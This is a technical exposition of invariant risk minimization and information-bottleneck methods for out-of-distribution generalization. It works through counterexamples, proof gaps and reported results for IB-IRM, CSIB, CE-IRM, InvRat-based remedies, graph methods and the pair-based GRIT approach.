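The comparison also works for the output of a linear classifier. With weights 1 and 0.5, the weighted sum takes four values in training and has an entropy of 1.47 bits, compared with two values and 1 bit when the spurious feature has no weight. The comparison must use the entropy of the sum before the classifier applies the threshold, because all classifiers without training errors then output the correct labels and so have the same entropy after thresholding.

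### Why low entropy is not enough

The two-bit example did not need the invariance constraint. Ahuja and colleagues give another example in which the bottleneck without this constraint selects the spurious feature:

$$Y^e = X_1^e \oplus X_2^e \oplus N^e, \qquad X_{spu}^e = Y^e \oplus V^e.$$

All the variables are bits. The label is the XOR of two invariant features, except that the noise $N^e$ flips some labels. The spurious feature is an imperfect copy of the label. Suppose the invariant features are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the noise flips 20% of the labels, and the copy is wrong 5% of the time in one training environment and 15% in the other.

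The invariant features have an entropy of two bits and allow a training error of 20%. The copy has an entropy of one bit and an average error of 10%, so it is simpler and more accurate. A learner without the invariance constraint would therefore not select the two invariant features at any error threshold. A representation that computed their XOR would also need only one bit, but its error would still be 20%.

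The invariance constraint does rule out the copy, for the same reason as the watermark in the previous section, provided the loss evaluates probabilities.

Earlier work argued that a bottleneck makes models more robust because it filters out features only weakly correlated with the label. Ahuja and colleagues point out that these features may be the invariant ones, which the learner should keep.

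### The combined problem

Information bottleneck invariant risk minimization (IB-IRM) solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h^{i}(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R^{i}(w \circ \Phi) \le r^{th}$$

and subject to the IRM constraint. Here $n$ is the number of training environments, $h^{i}$ is the entropy of the output in environment $i$, and $r^{th}$ is the highest average risk the learner will accept. IB-ERM is the same problem without the IRM constraint.

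IB-IRM selects the predictor with the least entropy from the invariant predictors that are accurate enough. Neural networks more often apply a bottleneck to a hidden layer. Ahuja and colleagues apply it to the output because this makes the analysis easier and the models in their theory are linear. Their results also hold if average risk is the objective and entropy is a constraint.

In the two-bit example, a risk threshold of 10% would admit the spurious feature on its own, and that feature has the same entropy as the invariant one. In the classification theorem below, the threshold is the flip probability $q$, which a learner does not normally know. A learner could estimate $q$ by solving ERM or IRM first and using the resulting training risk, since both methods reach $q$ in the fully informative case. In the partially informative case, ERM's risk can be lower than any invariant predictor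 can achieve, so IB-IRM would need to use IRM's risk as its threshold.

### The theorem for fully informative features

For the fully informative classification model, Ahuja and colleagues again assume that the invariant features are bounded, have a margin and satisfy support overlap. They do not require support overlap for the spurious features. Instead, they specify how these features arise in the training environments:

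$$Z_{spu}^e \leftarrow A Z_{inv}^e + W^e.$$

In every training environment, the spurious features equal the same matrix $A$ times the invariant features, plus noise $W^e$. The noise is bounded, has mean zero and, as the proof requires, is independent of the invariant features. Unseen environments need not follow this relation, so the spurious features may take any values there.

The theorem states that, under these conditions and with $r^{th} = q$, every solution of IB-ERM or IB-IRM achieves OOD generalization. ERM and IRM still fail because some of their solutions give weight to the spurious features.

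The proof assumes that a solution gives weight to the spurious features and then finds a better predictor, which is a contradiction. Let the weights be $a$ on the invariant features and $b$ on the spurious ones. Substituting the equation for the spurious features splits the score into two parts:

$$a \cdot Z_{inv}^e + b \cdot Z_{spu}^e = (a + A^\top b) \cdot Z_{inv}^e + b \cdot W^e.$$

The first part depends only on the invariant features, and the second is pure noise. The better predictor, which I will call the reduced predictor, keeps only the first part.

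The reduced predictor makes the same predictions in training. The threshold is the lowest possible error, so the original predictor must agree with the true labeling rule on all the training data. When the invariant features give a label of 1 before noise, the original score is zero or more for every value of $W^e$. The reduced score is the average of these scores because $W^e$ has mean zero, so it is also zero or more. When the label before noise is 0, all the original scores are negative, so the reduced score is negative too.

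The reduced predictor also has less entropy. For independent variables $U$ and $V$ that take finitely many values,

$$H(U+V) - H(V) = I(U+V;\, U) \ge 0,$$

so adding independent noise never lowers the entropy. If neither variable is constant, it always raises it. The sum can reach its maximum only when both variables are at their maximum, so it gives some information about each of them, and the mutual information is positive. Here $U$ is the reduced score, which can't be constant when both labels occur, and $V$ is the noise term $b \cdot W^e$.

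The reduced predictor also satisfies the invariance constraint, because no predictor has an error below $q$ in any environment. It is therefore better than the supposed solution for both IB-ERM and IB-IRM, so every solution has $b = 0$ and labels all the training values of the invariant features correctly. Because of support overlap, the same holds in unseen environments.

Suppose the invariant feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the label is its sign, and the spurious feature equals the invariant one plus noise of −0.5 or 0.5. A predictor with a weight of 1 on the invariant feature and 0.5 on the spurious one produces scores of −1.75, −1.25, 1.25 and 1.75, which have two bits of entropy. The reduced predictor has a weight of 1.5 on the invariant feature alone and produces scores of −1.5 and 1.5, which have one bit. In an unseen environment where the invariant feature is 1 and the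 spurious feature is −4, the original predictor's score is −1 and the reduced predictor's is 1.5, so only the reduced predictor is right.

The noise must not cancel out. Suppose one spurious feature is $Z_{inv} + W$ and another is $Z_{inv} - W$, where $W$ is noise. Their sum is always $2Z_{inv}$ in training, so a predictor that uses the sum has the same entropy as one that uses only the invariant feature. The theorem for discrete features requires each component of the noise to take at least two values, which does not exclude this case.

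The condition on the spurious features is sufficient but not necessary. The two-bit example does not satisfy it, because no linear function of the invariant bit leaves a remainder that is independent of that bit. Comparing the entropies directly shows that the bottleneck works there anyway.

Mixing the features into the input does not affect the argument, because it concerns the entropy of the output.

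### Continuous outputs and the size of the weights

For a continuous output, $h^{i}$ is the differential entropy, the average negative logarithm of the density. Unlike the entropy of a discrete variable, it depends on the variable's scale and can be negative. For example, a uniform variable has a differential entropy of 0 bits over an interval of width 1 and −3 bits over an interval of width 1/8.

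With the 0–1 loss, halving all the weights changes no prediction but lowers the differential entropy by one bit, so a learner could lower the entropy without limit by shrinking the predictor toward zero. To prevent this, Ahuja and colleagues add a small independent noise term to the output, which keeps the entropy above that of the noise. They also require the norm of the weights to stay above a fixed minimum.

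The published proof has a gap because it does not check that the reduced predictor still meets the minimum norm. Suppose the absolute value of the invariant feature is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, both signs are equally likely, and the label is the sign. The spurious feature equals the invariant feature plus noise uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. The table compares two predictors whose weights have norm 1, the assumed minimum.

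| Weights | Score in training | Range of its absolute value | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | $Z_{inv}$ | 1 to 2 | 1 bit |
| 0.8 and −0.6 | $0.2\,Z_{inv} - 0.6\,W$ | 0.14 to 0.46 | −0.89 bits |

Both predictors label all the training data correctly, but the one that uses the spurious feature has lower entropy because its two weights nearly cancel, which makes its scores small. That predictor's reduced version has a single weight of 0.2, which is below the minimum. Every solution here therefore uses the spurious feature and fails in some unseen environments. For example, if the invariant feature is 1 and the spurious feature is 2, the predictor that uses both gives a score of −0.4.

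Requiring every training score to have an absolute value of at least 1, instead of setting a minimum for the weights, would close this gap. The reduced predictor would also meet this requirement because its scores are averages of the original ones. In the example, the second predictor would have to be scaled up by a factor of about 7, which would raise its entropy to 1.95 bits. The version of the theorem for discrete features needs no such minimum because rescaling does not change discrete entropy.

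### Partially informative regression

The second part of the theorem covers linear regression in which the spurious features correlate with the label noise in at least one training environment. It assumes more than $2d$ training environments in linear general position, as in the earlier theorem on IRM. Under these conditions, IRM and IB-IRM achieve OOD generalization, while ERM and IB-ERM fail.

The bottleneck does not help here. The invariance constraint leaves only two predictors, the invariant one and the zero predictor, which always outputs zero. The zero predictor has the least entropy, so the error threshold must exclude it. In the regression example with variances of 1 and 2, the invariant predictor has an average error of 1.5 and the zero predictor 3, so the threshold must be at least 1.5 and less than 3. The theorem as stated also allows a threshold equal to the zero predictor's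 error, but IB-IRM would then select the zero predictor. The proof in the appendix uses the strict inequality.

IB-ERM fails because nothing in it rules out using the spurious feature. If the threshold equals the lowest possible training error, 0.60 in the example, only the ERM predictor meets it. A looser threshold of 1.5 would admit the invariant predictor, but also many lower-entropy predictors that use the spurious feature.

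### Partially informative classification

A partially informative classification problem can require both the invariance and bottleneck constraints, as in the earlier example with the animal, the ground and the watermark. The invariance constraint leaves a tie between the animal alone and the animal together with the ground. The bottleneck selects the animal alone because its entropy is 1 bit, while the animal and the ground together have 1.47 bits.

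IB-ERM does not work here. If its threshold matches ERM's loss, the classifier must use the watermark to reach that loss. The animal alone can meet a looser threshold of 0.72 bits, but so can the watermark alone, which has the same entropy as the animal.

Ahuja and colleagues prove that IB-IRM succeeds in a more general version with any number of binary features. The conditions are more restrictive than in the fully informative theorem, because the representation can only keep or drop each feature, and the distribution of the invariant features and the label noise is the same in every environment. The proof uses the logarithmic loss and the entropy of the representation instead of the entropy of the output.

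### The guarantees compared

The next table lists the guarantees from the conference version of Ahuja and colleagues' paper. "No" means some of the method's solutions fail, although training may still find one that works.

| Task | Invariant features | Support overlap, invariant features | Support overlap, spurious features | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classification | Fully or partially informative | No | Yes or no | No | No | No | No |
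| Linear classification | Fully informative | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear classification | Partially informative | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Linear classification | Fully informative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear classification | Partially informative | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Linear regression | Fully informative | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
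| Linear regression | Partially informative | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The first row is the impossibility theorem, which applies to every algorithm. IB-IRM has a guarantee in all the other rows. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend it when nobody knows whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative.

However, the rows depend on different additional conditions. The guarantee for fully informative classification without overlap of the spurious features requires the linear equation with independent noise. The corresponding partially informative row requires the binary model, with features that the representation either keeps or drops. When both kinds of features satisfy support overlap, the fully informative result requires overlap for the two jointly. The conference version required it only for each separately, which a later revision corrected. The partially informative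 row with overlap comes from the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which IRM needs more training environments than there are spurious features. A learner who doesn't know which case applies usually can't check these conditions either.

### Replacing entropy with variance

Entropy is hard to minimize directly when training a neural network, so Ahuja and colleagues replace it in three steps. They first turn the constraints into penalties, using the IRMv1 gradient penalty for invariance. Next, they replace the average entropy within each environment by the entropy of the pooled outputs, which is never smaller. Finally, they use the fact that a Gaussian has the highest differential entropy of all distributions with the same variance:

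$$h(\Phi) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(2\pi e\, \mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\big).$$

Lowering the variance lowers this upper bound. The resulting loss is

$$\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \Big).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the practical form of IB-ERM, and with $\gamma = 0$ it is IRMv1. Variance can't be negative, so the loss needs no added noise. It also needs no minimum norm if the risk is the logarithmic or squared loss, because shrinking the output to zero makes the predictions worse. A large $\gamma$ still shrinks the output considerably.

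In the two-bit example, the variance penalty favors the right classifier. Write the features and labels as −1 and 1, and let $m$ be the score of an example multiplied by its label. The average score is zero, so the variance is the average of $m^2$. With the exponential loss, which Ahuja and colleagues use for this analysis, the IB-ERM objective is the average of

$$e^{-m} + \gamma m^2.$$

This expression has its minimum at a single value of $m$, about 1.33 for $\gamma = 0.1$. The objective is therefore lowest when every example has this value, which requires a spurious weight of zero. Training also approaches this solution faster with the penalty than without it.

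The penalty thus favors equal margins, like the method of Puli and colleagues, and has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the stable feature takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. Among classifiers without training errors, the one that ignores the shortcut has an output entropy of 2 bits and all the others have 2.47, so an exact entropy constraint would select the right one. But with a large variance penalty, the ratio of the weights approaches that of least-squares regression, which relies on the shortcut and misclassifies 5% of the training examples. Its error would be 45% on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

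For squared loss, the variance penalty only rescales ERM's predictor. When inputs and labels have mean zero, IB-ERM divides ERM's weights by $1 + \gamma$. In the regression example, $\gamma = 1$ changes the weights from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.3, so the predictor still relies on the spurious feature in the same proportion. In IB-IRM, the variance penalty also works against the IRMv1 penalty, which increases when rescaling the output would lower the risk.

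The Gaussian bound can be very loose for classifiers, whose outputs often cluster around a few values. If the output is −1 or 1 plus uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05, its differential entropy is −2.3 bits, while the bound is 2.05 bits. Tightening the clusters lowers the entropy without limit but hardly changes the variance. Ahuja and colleagues defend the approximation by citing its success in their own experiments, including one with a 256-dimensional layer, and in earlier work on information bottlenecks. They leave tighter approximations for high-dimensional representations to future work.

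## When the bottleneck guarantee breaks, and other conditions that have been proposed

The bottleneck's guarantee for fully informative classification relies on a linear relation between the invariant and spurious features, independent noise, a known level of label noise and linear mixing. IB-ERM and IB-IRM can fail if any one of these conditions is not met.

### A spurious feature that is simpler and equally accurate

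Suppose the invariant feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability. The label is 1 if the value is positive and 0 if it is negative, except that 10% of labels are flipped at random. The spurious feature is either −1 or 1. In training it always equals the sign of the invariant feature, so it always matches the noise-free label. The flips are independent of both features, so the invariant feature is fully informative.

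Each feature alone gives a training error of 10%, the lowest possible. The invariant feature has an entropy of 2.58 bits and the spurious bit has an entropy of 1 bit, so IB-ERM selects the spurious bit. In every training environment, the probability of label 1 is 10% for one value of the spurious bit and 90% for the other. The spurious bit therefore satisfies the invariance constraint, even if the loss evaluates probabilities, and IB-IRM selects it too. In an unseen environment where the spurious bit is reversed, the error is 90%.

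A neural network could compute the sign of the invariant feature, and this sign also has an entropy of 1 bit. The bottleneck would then favor neither the sign nor the spurious bit. The training data cannot settle the choice either, because the same data could have come from a world in which the spurious bit determines the label and the invariant feature is merely correlated with it.

Deng and Jia give a similar example, in which the bit copies the recorded label. The two examples are the same if there is no label noise. If there is noise, copying the recorded label makes the invariant feature only partially informative.

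### The linear relation and the independent noise

The spurious bit can be written in the form that the theorem requires:

$$Z_{spu} = \tfrac{1}{3} Z_{inv} + W.$$

When $Z_{inv}$ is 2, 3 or 4, the remainder $W$ is 1/3, 0 or −1/3. When $Z_{inv}$ is −2, −3 or −4, the signs of $W$ are reversed. $W$ is bounded, has mean zero and takes more than one value, so it meets every condition stated in the theorem by Ahuja and colleagues. But $W$ is a function of $Z_{inv}$, so the two aren't independent.

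The proof removes $W$ from a predictor and relies on the entropy falling as a result. Here, removing $W$ from the bit leaves $Z_{inv}/3$, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to 2.58 bits. This can happen only because $W$ depends on $Z_{inv}$.

Independent noise is not enough if the relation isn't linear. Suppose the spurious feature is the sign of the invariant feature plus independent noise of −0.1 or 0.1. It takes four values and has an entropy of 2 bits, still less than 2.58. Removing the noise would leave only the sign, which no linear predictor can compute from the invariant feature. The better predictor used in the proof is therefore unavailable, and the bottleneck selects the spurious feature.

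### The risk threshold

Now suppose the bit disagrees with the noise-free label in 1% of the training examples. Its error rises to 10.8%, so a threshold of exactly 10% excludes it and the bottleneck selects the invariant feature. A threshold of 10.8% or more admits the bit, which again has the lowest entropy. No predictor qualifies if the threshold is below 10%.

The learner must therefore know the noise level to within 0.8 percentage points, and the threshold has to be more exact as exceptions become rarer. In practice, a penalty weight replaces the threshold. It has to strike the same balance, but it is not directly tied to the noise level.

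### Linear mixing

Ahuja and colleagues extend several of their results to linear mixing that is not invertible. Nonlinear mixing causes a different problem. Suppose the spurious feature is −1 or 1 in training and the learner receives

$$x_1 = Z_{inv} + Z_{spu}^2, \qquad x_2 = Z_{spu}.$$

This mixing is invertible, since $x_1 - x_2^2$ recovers the invariant feature. But $x_2^2$ is always 1 in training, so $x_1 - 1$ equals $x_1 - x_2^2$ on every training example. Predictors based on these two expressions therefore have the same training error and entropy, and the bottleneck doesn't favor either. If the spurious feature is 3 in an unseen environment, $x_1 - 1$ equals $Z_{inv} + 8$, and the predictor that uses it gives label 1 to every example.

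A linear learner can't represent the right answer here. The linear theorem avoids such ties because it assumes noise in the spurious features, which makes any use of them show up in the training outputs.

### How easily a spurious feature can separate the labels

Deng and Jia prove a general version of the failure. They assume that a hyperplane in the space of spurious features separates the two labels across all the training data, and that these features have less entropy than the invariant ones in each training environment. Under these assumptions, ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail for any threshold, even when the invariant features satisfy support overlap.

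In one example, the spurious feature is always −2 in the first training environment and always 2 in the second. The invariant feature is the spurious feature plus or minus 1, so it is −3 or −1 in the first environment and 1 or 3 in the second. In training, the spurious feature determines the noise-free label and has zero entropy within each environment. In the unseen environment, the spurious feature is always 1, while the invariant feature is −1 or 3 with equal probability. A classifier that uses the spurious feature is wrong half the time there, even though both values of the invariant feature occurred in training.

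Perfect separation is more likely when there are many spurious features. In a space of $o$ dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always split $o$ randomly placed points into any two groups. If the spurious features take one value per label in each environment, $n$ environments produce only $2n$ points. With 100 spurious features, separation is therefore likely with fewer than 50 environments. Real backgrounds vary a good deal within an environment, which adds points and makes perfect separation less likely.

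### Asking a person about altered inputs

Since the training data may not distinguish the two kinds of feature, Deng and Jia add information from outside them. Their method, counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), works in rounds:

1. Train a predictor with IB-ERM.
2. Split the input into the directions that the predictor uses and those it ignores.
3. Take one training example and make two altered copies. In one copy, set the used directions to a very large negative value, and in the other to a very large positive value. Leave the ignored directions unchanged.
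4. Ask a person to label both copies. If the labels differ, keep the predictor. If they are the same, delete the used directions from the input and start again.

In the bit example, the first round selects the bit. The two altered copies have opposite bits but the same invariant feature, so a person gives them the same label and the method deletes the bit. The second round can use only the invariant feature. Changing it from very low to very high changes the label, so the method stops.

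Deng and Jia prove that CSIB achieves OOD generalization even with a single training environment. They replace support overlap with their weaker assumption about optimal classifiers, described earlier. The theorem covers the linear relation used by Ahuja and colleagues. It also covers the reverse relation, in which the invariant features equal a linear function of the spurious ones plus noise, provided the spurious features separate the labels. A third case it covers is spurious features generated from the recorded label, which is a partially informative case if the labels are noisy. The theorem still requires the threshold to equal the noise level.

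The theorem is stated for any invertible mixing, but the procedure seems to need a rotation, the only kind of mixing in Deng and Jia's synthetic experiments. In an earlier example, the inputs were $x_1 = Z_{inv}$ and $x_2 = 2Z_{inv} + Z_{spu}$. A predictor that uses only the spurious feature computes $x_2 - 2x_1$, so Step 3 moves the input along the direction (−2, 1), which changes $x_1$ and hence the invariant feature. The two copies then get different labels, and the method keeps the spurious predictor.

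The next table gives the average test error on three synthetic problems with three training environments.

| Problem | Features with less entropy | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels, background always matches the animal | Invariant | 45% | 45% | 22% | 23% | 22% |
| Invariant features equal the spurious ones plus noise | Spurious | 40% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
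| Spurious features follow the label; invariant features have a large margin | Spurious | 18% | 21% | 50% | 50% | 11% |

On the last problem, ERM does fairly well, with an error of 18%, because gradient descent favors features with a large margin, which here are the invariant ones. Adding the bottleneck raises the error to 50%, as expected from the counterexample. CSIB's error averages 11%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and its best run had no errors. Deng and Jia attribute the failed runs to using variance in place of entropy.

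On a version of the original colored MNIST, CSIB reached 60% accuracy, compared with 44% for IB-IRM, 20% for IRM and 10% for both ERM and IB-ERM. A classifier that uses only the digit can reach at most 75%. CSIB used human answers that the other methods did not have, so the comparison mainly measures the value of those answers. Such answers would be harder to get for photographs, where pushing a learned direction to an extreme value may produce an image that nobody can label.

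### Minimizing entropy within each class

Other remedies keep to the ordinary training data and change the objective. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features*, add a penalty on $H(Z \mid Y)$ to IRMv1, where $Z$ is the learned representation. This is the entropy that remains in the representation once the label is known, so the penalty favors features that vary little within a class. Because

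$$H(Z \mid Y) = H(Z) + H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y),$$

and $H(Y)$ is fixed, the method amounts to IB-IRM with an extra term for the remaining uncertainty about the label.

In the two-bit example with 90% agreement, the conditional entropy is 0.47 bits for a representation that keeps the spurious feature, with or without the invariant one. It is zero for a representation that keeps only the invariant feature or keeps nothing. Between these two, the prediction loss in the objective favors the invariant feature.

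The theorem assumes that the learned feature is a mixture $aZ_{inv} + bZ_{spu}$. It also assumes that the invariant and spurious features are independent given the label, and that the learned feature and both of its components have variance 1 within each class. It follows that $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, and a standard inequality for sums of independent variables gives

$$H(Z \mid Y) \ge a^2 H(Z_{inv} \mid Y) + b^2 H(Z_{spu} \mid Y).$$

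The last assumption is that the spurious feature has more entropy within a class than the invariant one. Any weight on the spurious feature then raises $H(Z \mid Y)$ above $H(Z_{inv} \mid Y)$, so capping $H(Z \mid Y)$ at exactly $H(Z_{inv} \mid Y)$ leaves only the invariant feature. The learner has no access to this value, just as it has no access to the noise level in IB-IRM.

The entropy assumption excludes the counterexample but does not solve it. Without label noise, the spurious bit has no entropy given the label, while the invariant feature still has 1.58 bits, so the penalty would again select the spurious bit.

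Independence given the label also restricts where the theorem is useful. In the fully informative case, the spurious feature is independent of the label given the invariant feature. If random flips make both labels possible for every value of the invariant feature, the two independence conditions together imply that the spurious feature is unrelated to both the label and the invariant feature, so there is no spurious correlation to remove. The theorem is therefore useful in the fully informative case only if the labels have no such flips. It can also cover partially informative problems in which the spurious feature is a copy of the label, provided the entropy assumption holds.

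The method, called CE-IRM, reached 85.7% on the ten-class colored MNIST, compared with 71.8% for IB-ERM and IB-IRM. On one of the linear unit tests with six environments and scrambled features, it reached 90% and IRM reached 86%, but the difference means little because the standard deviations were 17 and 18 points. On the original colored MNIST, it reached only 17.5%, far below chance. Nguyen and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the paper by Ahuja and colleagues rather than rerunning those methods.

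They explain the large gain by noting that color and digit are independent given the label in the ten-class dataset. But the same is true of the original colored MNIST, where the method fails. The assumption about entropy may explain the difference. In the ten-class dataset, the label determines the digit but not the color. In the original dataset, if the two classes are equally common, the preliminary label has 0.81 bits of entropy given the final label, while the color has only 0.61 bits in the pooled training data. Even the simplest useful summary of the digit therefore violates the assumption.

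### Fake invariance

Chen and colleagues study the problem for methods based on *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), or InvRat, which tries to select the part of an input that explains the label. In a review, for example, comments on the palate may correlate with the score for smell without explaining it. InvRat maximizes the information that the selected part carries about the label, on the condition that the environment adds no more once that part is known. It trains one predictor that receives the environment as input and one that doesn't, and penalizes the representation if the predictor with the environment does better. A later method, invariant information bottleneck (IIB), also penalizes the information that the representation keeps about the input.

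Chen and colleagues call a feature fake invariant if it satisfies the constraint together with the invariant features but not by itself. In the earlier example with the animal and the watermark, the ground is fake invariant when the training environments have different proportions of grass and sand. Chen and colleagues equate fake invariant features with the spurious features of the fully informative graph, and their restructured causal model combines that graph with the partially informative one. In this model, one group of features depends on the label and the environment, and the fake invariant group depends on the invariant features and the environment.

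They also claim that IIB's bottleneck can't remove the fake invariant features, but their proposition does not establish this. It shows that some representation with a fake invariant part has a penalty no higher than that of all the invariant and fake invariant features combined. Showing that IIB fails would require comparing that representation's penalty with the penalty of the invariant features alone. The proposition's comparison also leaves out how well each representation predicts the label.

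Their remedy assumes that InvRat or IIB has already removed the first group. A small network then divides the remaining features into a selected part $Z$ and a rejected part $R$ by minimizing

$$H(Y \mid Z) - \lambda\, H(Y \mid R).$$

The selected part should predict the label well and the rejected part badly. The table applies this condition to the animal and the ground, assuming no label noise and a ground that differs from the animal in 10% of pictures.

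| Selected | Rejected | Label entropy given the selected part | Label entropy given the rejected part | Information shared by the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | Ground | 0 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Ground | Animal | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Both | Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Selecting the animal is better than selecting the ground, but selecting both is better still. Chen and colleagues recognize this. They prove that if the rejected part adds nothing to the selected part, and the selected part adds something to the rejected part, then the selection is either the invariant features alone or all the features. To avoid selecting all the features, they add a reward for information shared between the two parts. In the example, this works only if the reward's weight is larger than $\lambda$.

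The remedy does not work on the counterexample with the bit. The bit and the invariant feature predict the label equally well there, so swapping the selected and rejected parts does not change the objective.

Chen and colleagues test the method on colored digits in ten classes, each digit joined to an ordinary photograph. The color is the fake invariant feature, and the class of the photograph is the other spurious feature. The next table gives the accuracy on test data in which the color, the photograph or both are randomized.

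| Method | Color random | Photograph random | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 53.4% | 59.6% | 50.1% |
| IRM with a bottleneck | 70.4% | 67.0% | 59.7% |
| InvRat | 65.8% | 63.4% | 60.9% |
| InvRat with the remedy | 69.2% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| IIB | 69.4% | 71.0% | 66.2% |
| IIB with the remedy | 70.5% | 70.2% | 68.4% |

The remedy helps InvRat, mostly when the color changes. But an ordinary bottleneck raises IRM's accuracy by 17 points in the same test, almost to the level of the best method, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a bottleneck leaves fake invariant features in place. On five benchmarks of real images, the remedy raised the average accuracy of InvRat from 61.3% to 62.9% and that of IIB from 63.4% to 64.4%, compared with 61.6% for ERM. The reported averages include no measure of variation between runs, and nobody knows which features of those images are fake invariant,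 so the gains do not confirm the causal model.

### Reversing the invariance condition

Dongsung Huh and Avinash Baidya proposed a reciprocal form of IRM in 2022. It requires the expected features given the label, rather than the expected label given the features, to be the same in every environment.

This condition can detect some spurious features that IRM accepts in the fully informative case. In the two-bit example, the average of the spurious feature among examples with label 1 is $p^e$, which differs between environments, so a score that gives the feature weight violates the condition. But the condition rejects useful invariant features if their distribution within a class changes, as when one location has more young animals than another. If there is no label noise, the condition accepts the bit that always matches the label.

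### Methods for graphs

The distinction also appears in graph learning, where an input is a network of nodes and links, such as a molecule, and the invariant part is a subgraph that determines the label. Some methods assume the fully informative case. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) assumes that the rest of the graph is independent of the label given the invariant subgraph. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) makes the corresponding assumption for inputs in general.

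CIGA, a method from 2022, is meant for both cases. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) describes two versions. The first looks for a subgraph of limited size that shares as much information as possible with the subgraphs CIGA extracts from other graphs with the same label. The second drops the size limit and also makes the rest of the graph informative about the label, but no more informative than the selected subgraph.

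Halder and colleagues object that this last condition may be false in the partially informative case. In the original colored MNIST with equally common classes, for example, the digit gives 0.19 bits of information about the label, while the color gives 0.28 or 0.53 bits in the two training environments. Enforcing the condition could therefore push spurious content into the selected part.

Their alternative divides the information that two parts of the input give about the label into four amounts. Two are the amounts unique to each part, the third is redundant because both parts provide it, and the fourth is available only from the two together. They prove that, in the fully informative case, the spurious part has no unique information. In the animal and ground example, the animal has 0.47 bits of unique information, the other 0.53 bits are redundant, and the ground has no unique information.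 In the partially informative case, the spurious part can have either more or less unique information than the invariant part.

Halder and colleagues' method, redundancy-guided invariant graph learning (RIG), maximizes the information in the selected subgraph plus the redundant information it shares with the rest of the graph. This discourages selecting the whole graph, since an empty remainder shares nothing. But the redundant information stays the same if the two parts swap roles, so when the spurious part is more informative, the objective alone favors selecting it. Only an additional constraint can prevent this. RIG takes that constraint from GALA, a 2023 method. The constraint compares graphs that an ordinary model classifies correctly with graphs it misclassifies, assuming that the model relies on spurious features. Halder and colleagues do not prove that RIG finds the invariant subgraph.

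In their experiments, the constraint seems to matter more than the redundancy term. On a graph version of colored MNIST, CIGA's second version reached 22.6%, while GALA and RIG both reached 69.0%. On synthetic graphs with a strong spurious correlation, CIGA's second version reached 49.2%, GALA 76.5% and RIG 77.8%, and the difference between GALA and RIG is smaller than the standard deviation of either.

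### Pairs of inputs that differ only in what should not matter

Another source of information is a collection of pairs, such as the same bird against two backgrounds. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, use them without needing labels for the pairs. Their method starts from the features of a fixed, pretrained network and takes the difference $\delta_j$ between the two members of each pair. From $k$ pairs it computes

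$$\widetilde{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta_j \delta_j^\top.$$

The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in which the pairs differ most. GRIT removes a chosen number of these directions from the features and then trains a predictor on what remains, with ERM or another objective.

This resolves the counterexample with the bit. Two inputs with the same invariant feature and opposite bits differ only in the direction of the bit, so GRIT removes that direction. In ordinary training data the bit always matches the invariant feature, so someone has to create such a pair, for instance by editing a picture. Pairs also work in cases where CSIB's altered copies can mislead. If the inputs are $x_1 = Z_{inv}$ and $x_2 = 2Z_{inv} + Z_{spu}$, changing the spurious feature changes only $x_2$. Removing this direction leaves $x_1$, which is the invariant feature.

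The theory assumes only that some linear projection of the pretrained features has the same relation to the label in every environment. It does not require the invariant features to be fully informative. Whether a direction should be ignored depends on the pair, not on how much that direction reveals about the label.

The informativeness of the invariant features affects how much accuracy is lost when unstable features are removed. Removing the ground does not lower accuracy if the animal is fully informative, but removing the watermark in the earlier example raises the training error from 10% to 20%. Bai and colleagues also note that removing unstable features may lower accuracy in the training environments.

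The pairs must also vary everything that the predictor should ignore. If they change only the ground, the predictor can still use the watermark. Bai and colleagues found a similar effect on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a second object correlate with car type. Combining pairs that changed the background with pairs that changed the object gave higher accuracy on the worst group than either kind alone.

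Real pairs are noisy, since two photographs of the same bird may also differ in pose. Bai and colleagues assume that this noise has mean zero and the same variance in every direction. Let $\rho$ be that variance divided by the strength of the weakest real signal, meaning the unstable direction that the pairs vary least. If there are enough pairs and GRIT removes the right number of directions, the error in estimating the directions adds to the bound on risk an amount of order

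$$(\sqrt{\rho} + \rho)\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\eta)}{k}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\eta$. Four times as many pairs halve this term if $\rho$ stays the same. Many pairs that all vary the background do little for a second spurious feature that hardly varies in any of them. Removing too many directions can also delete invariant features.

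The bound still has a separate term for changes in the distribution of the invariant features. A learner can't infer how to label an unfamiliar shape from pairs that vary only the background, so the impossibility theorem for new values of the invariant features still applies.

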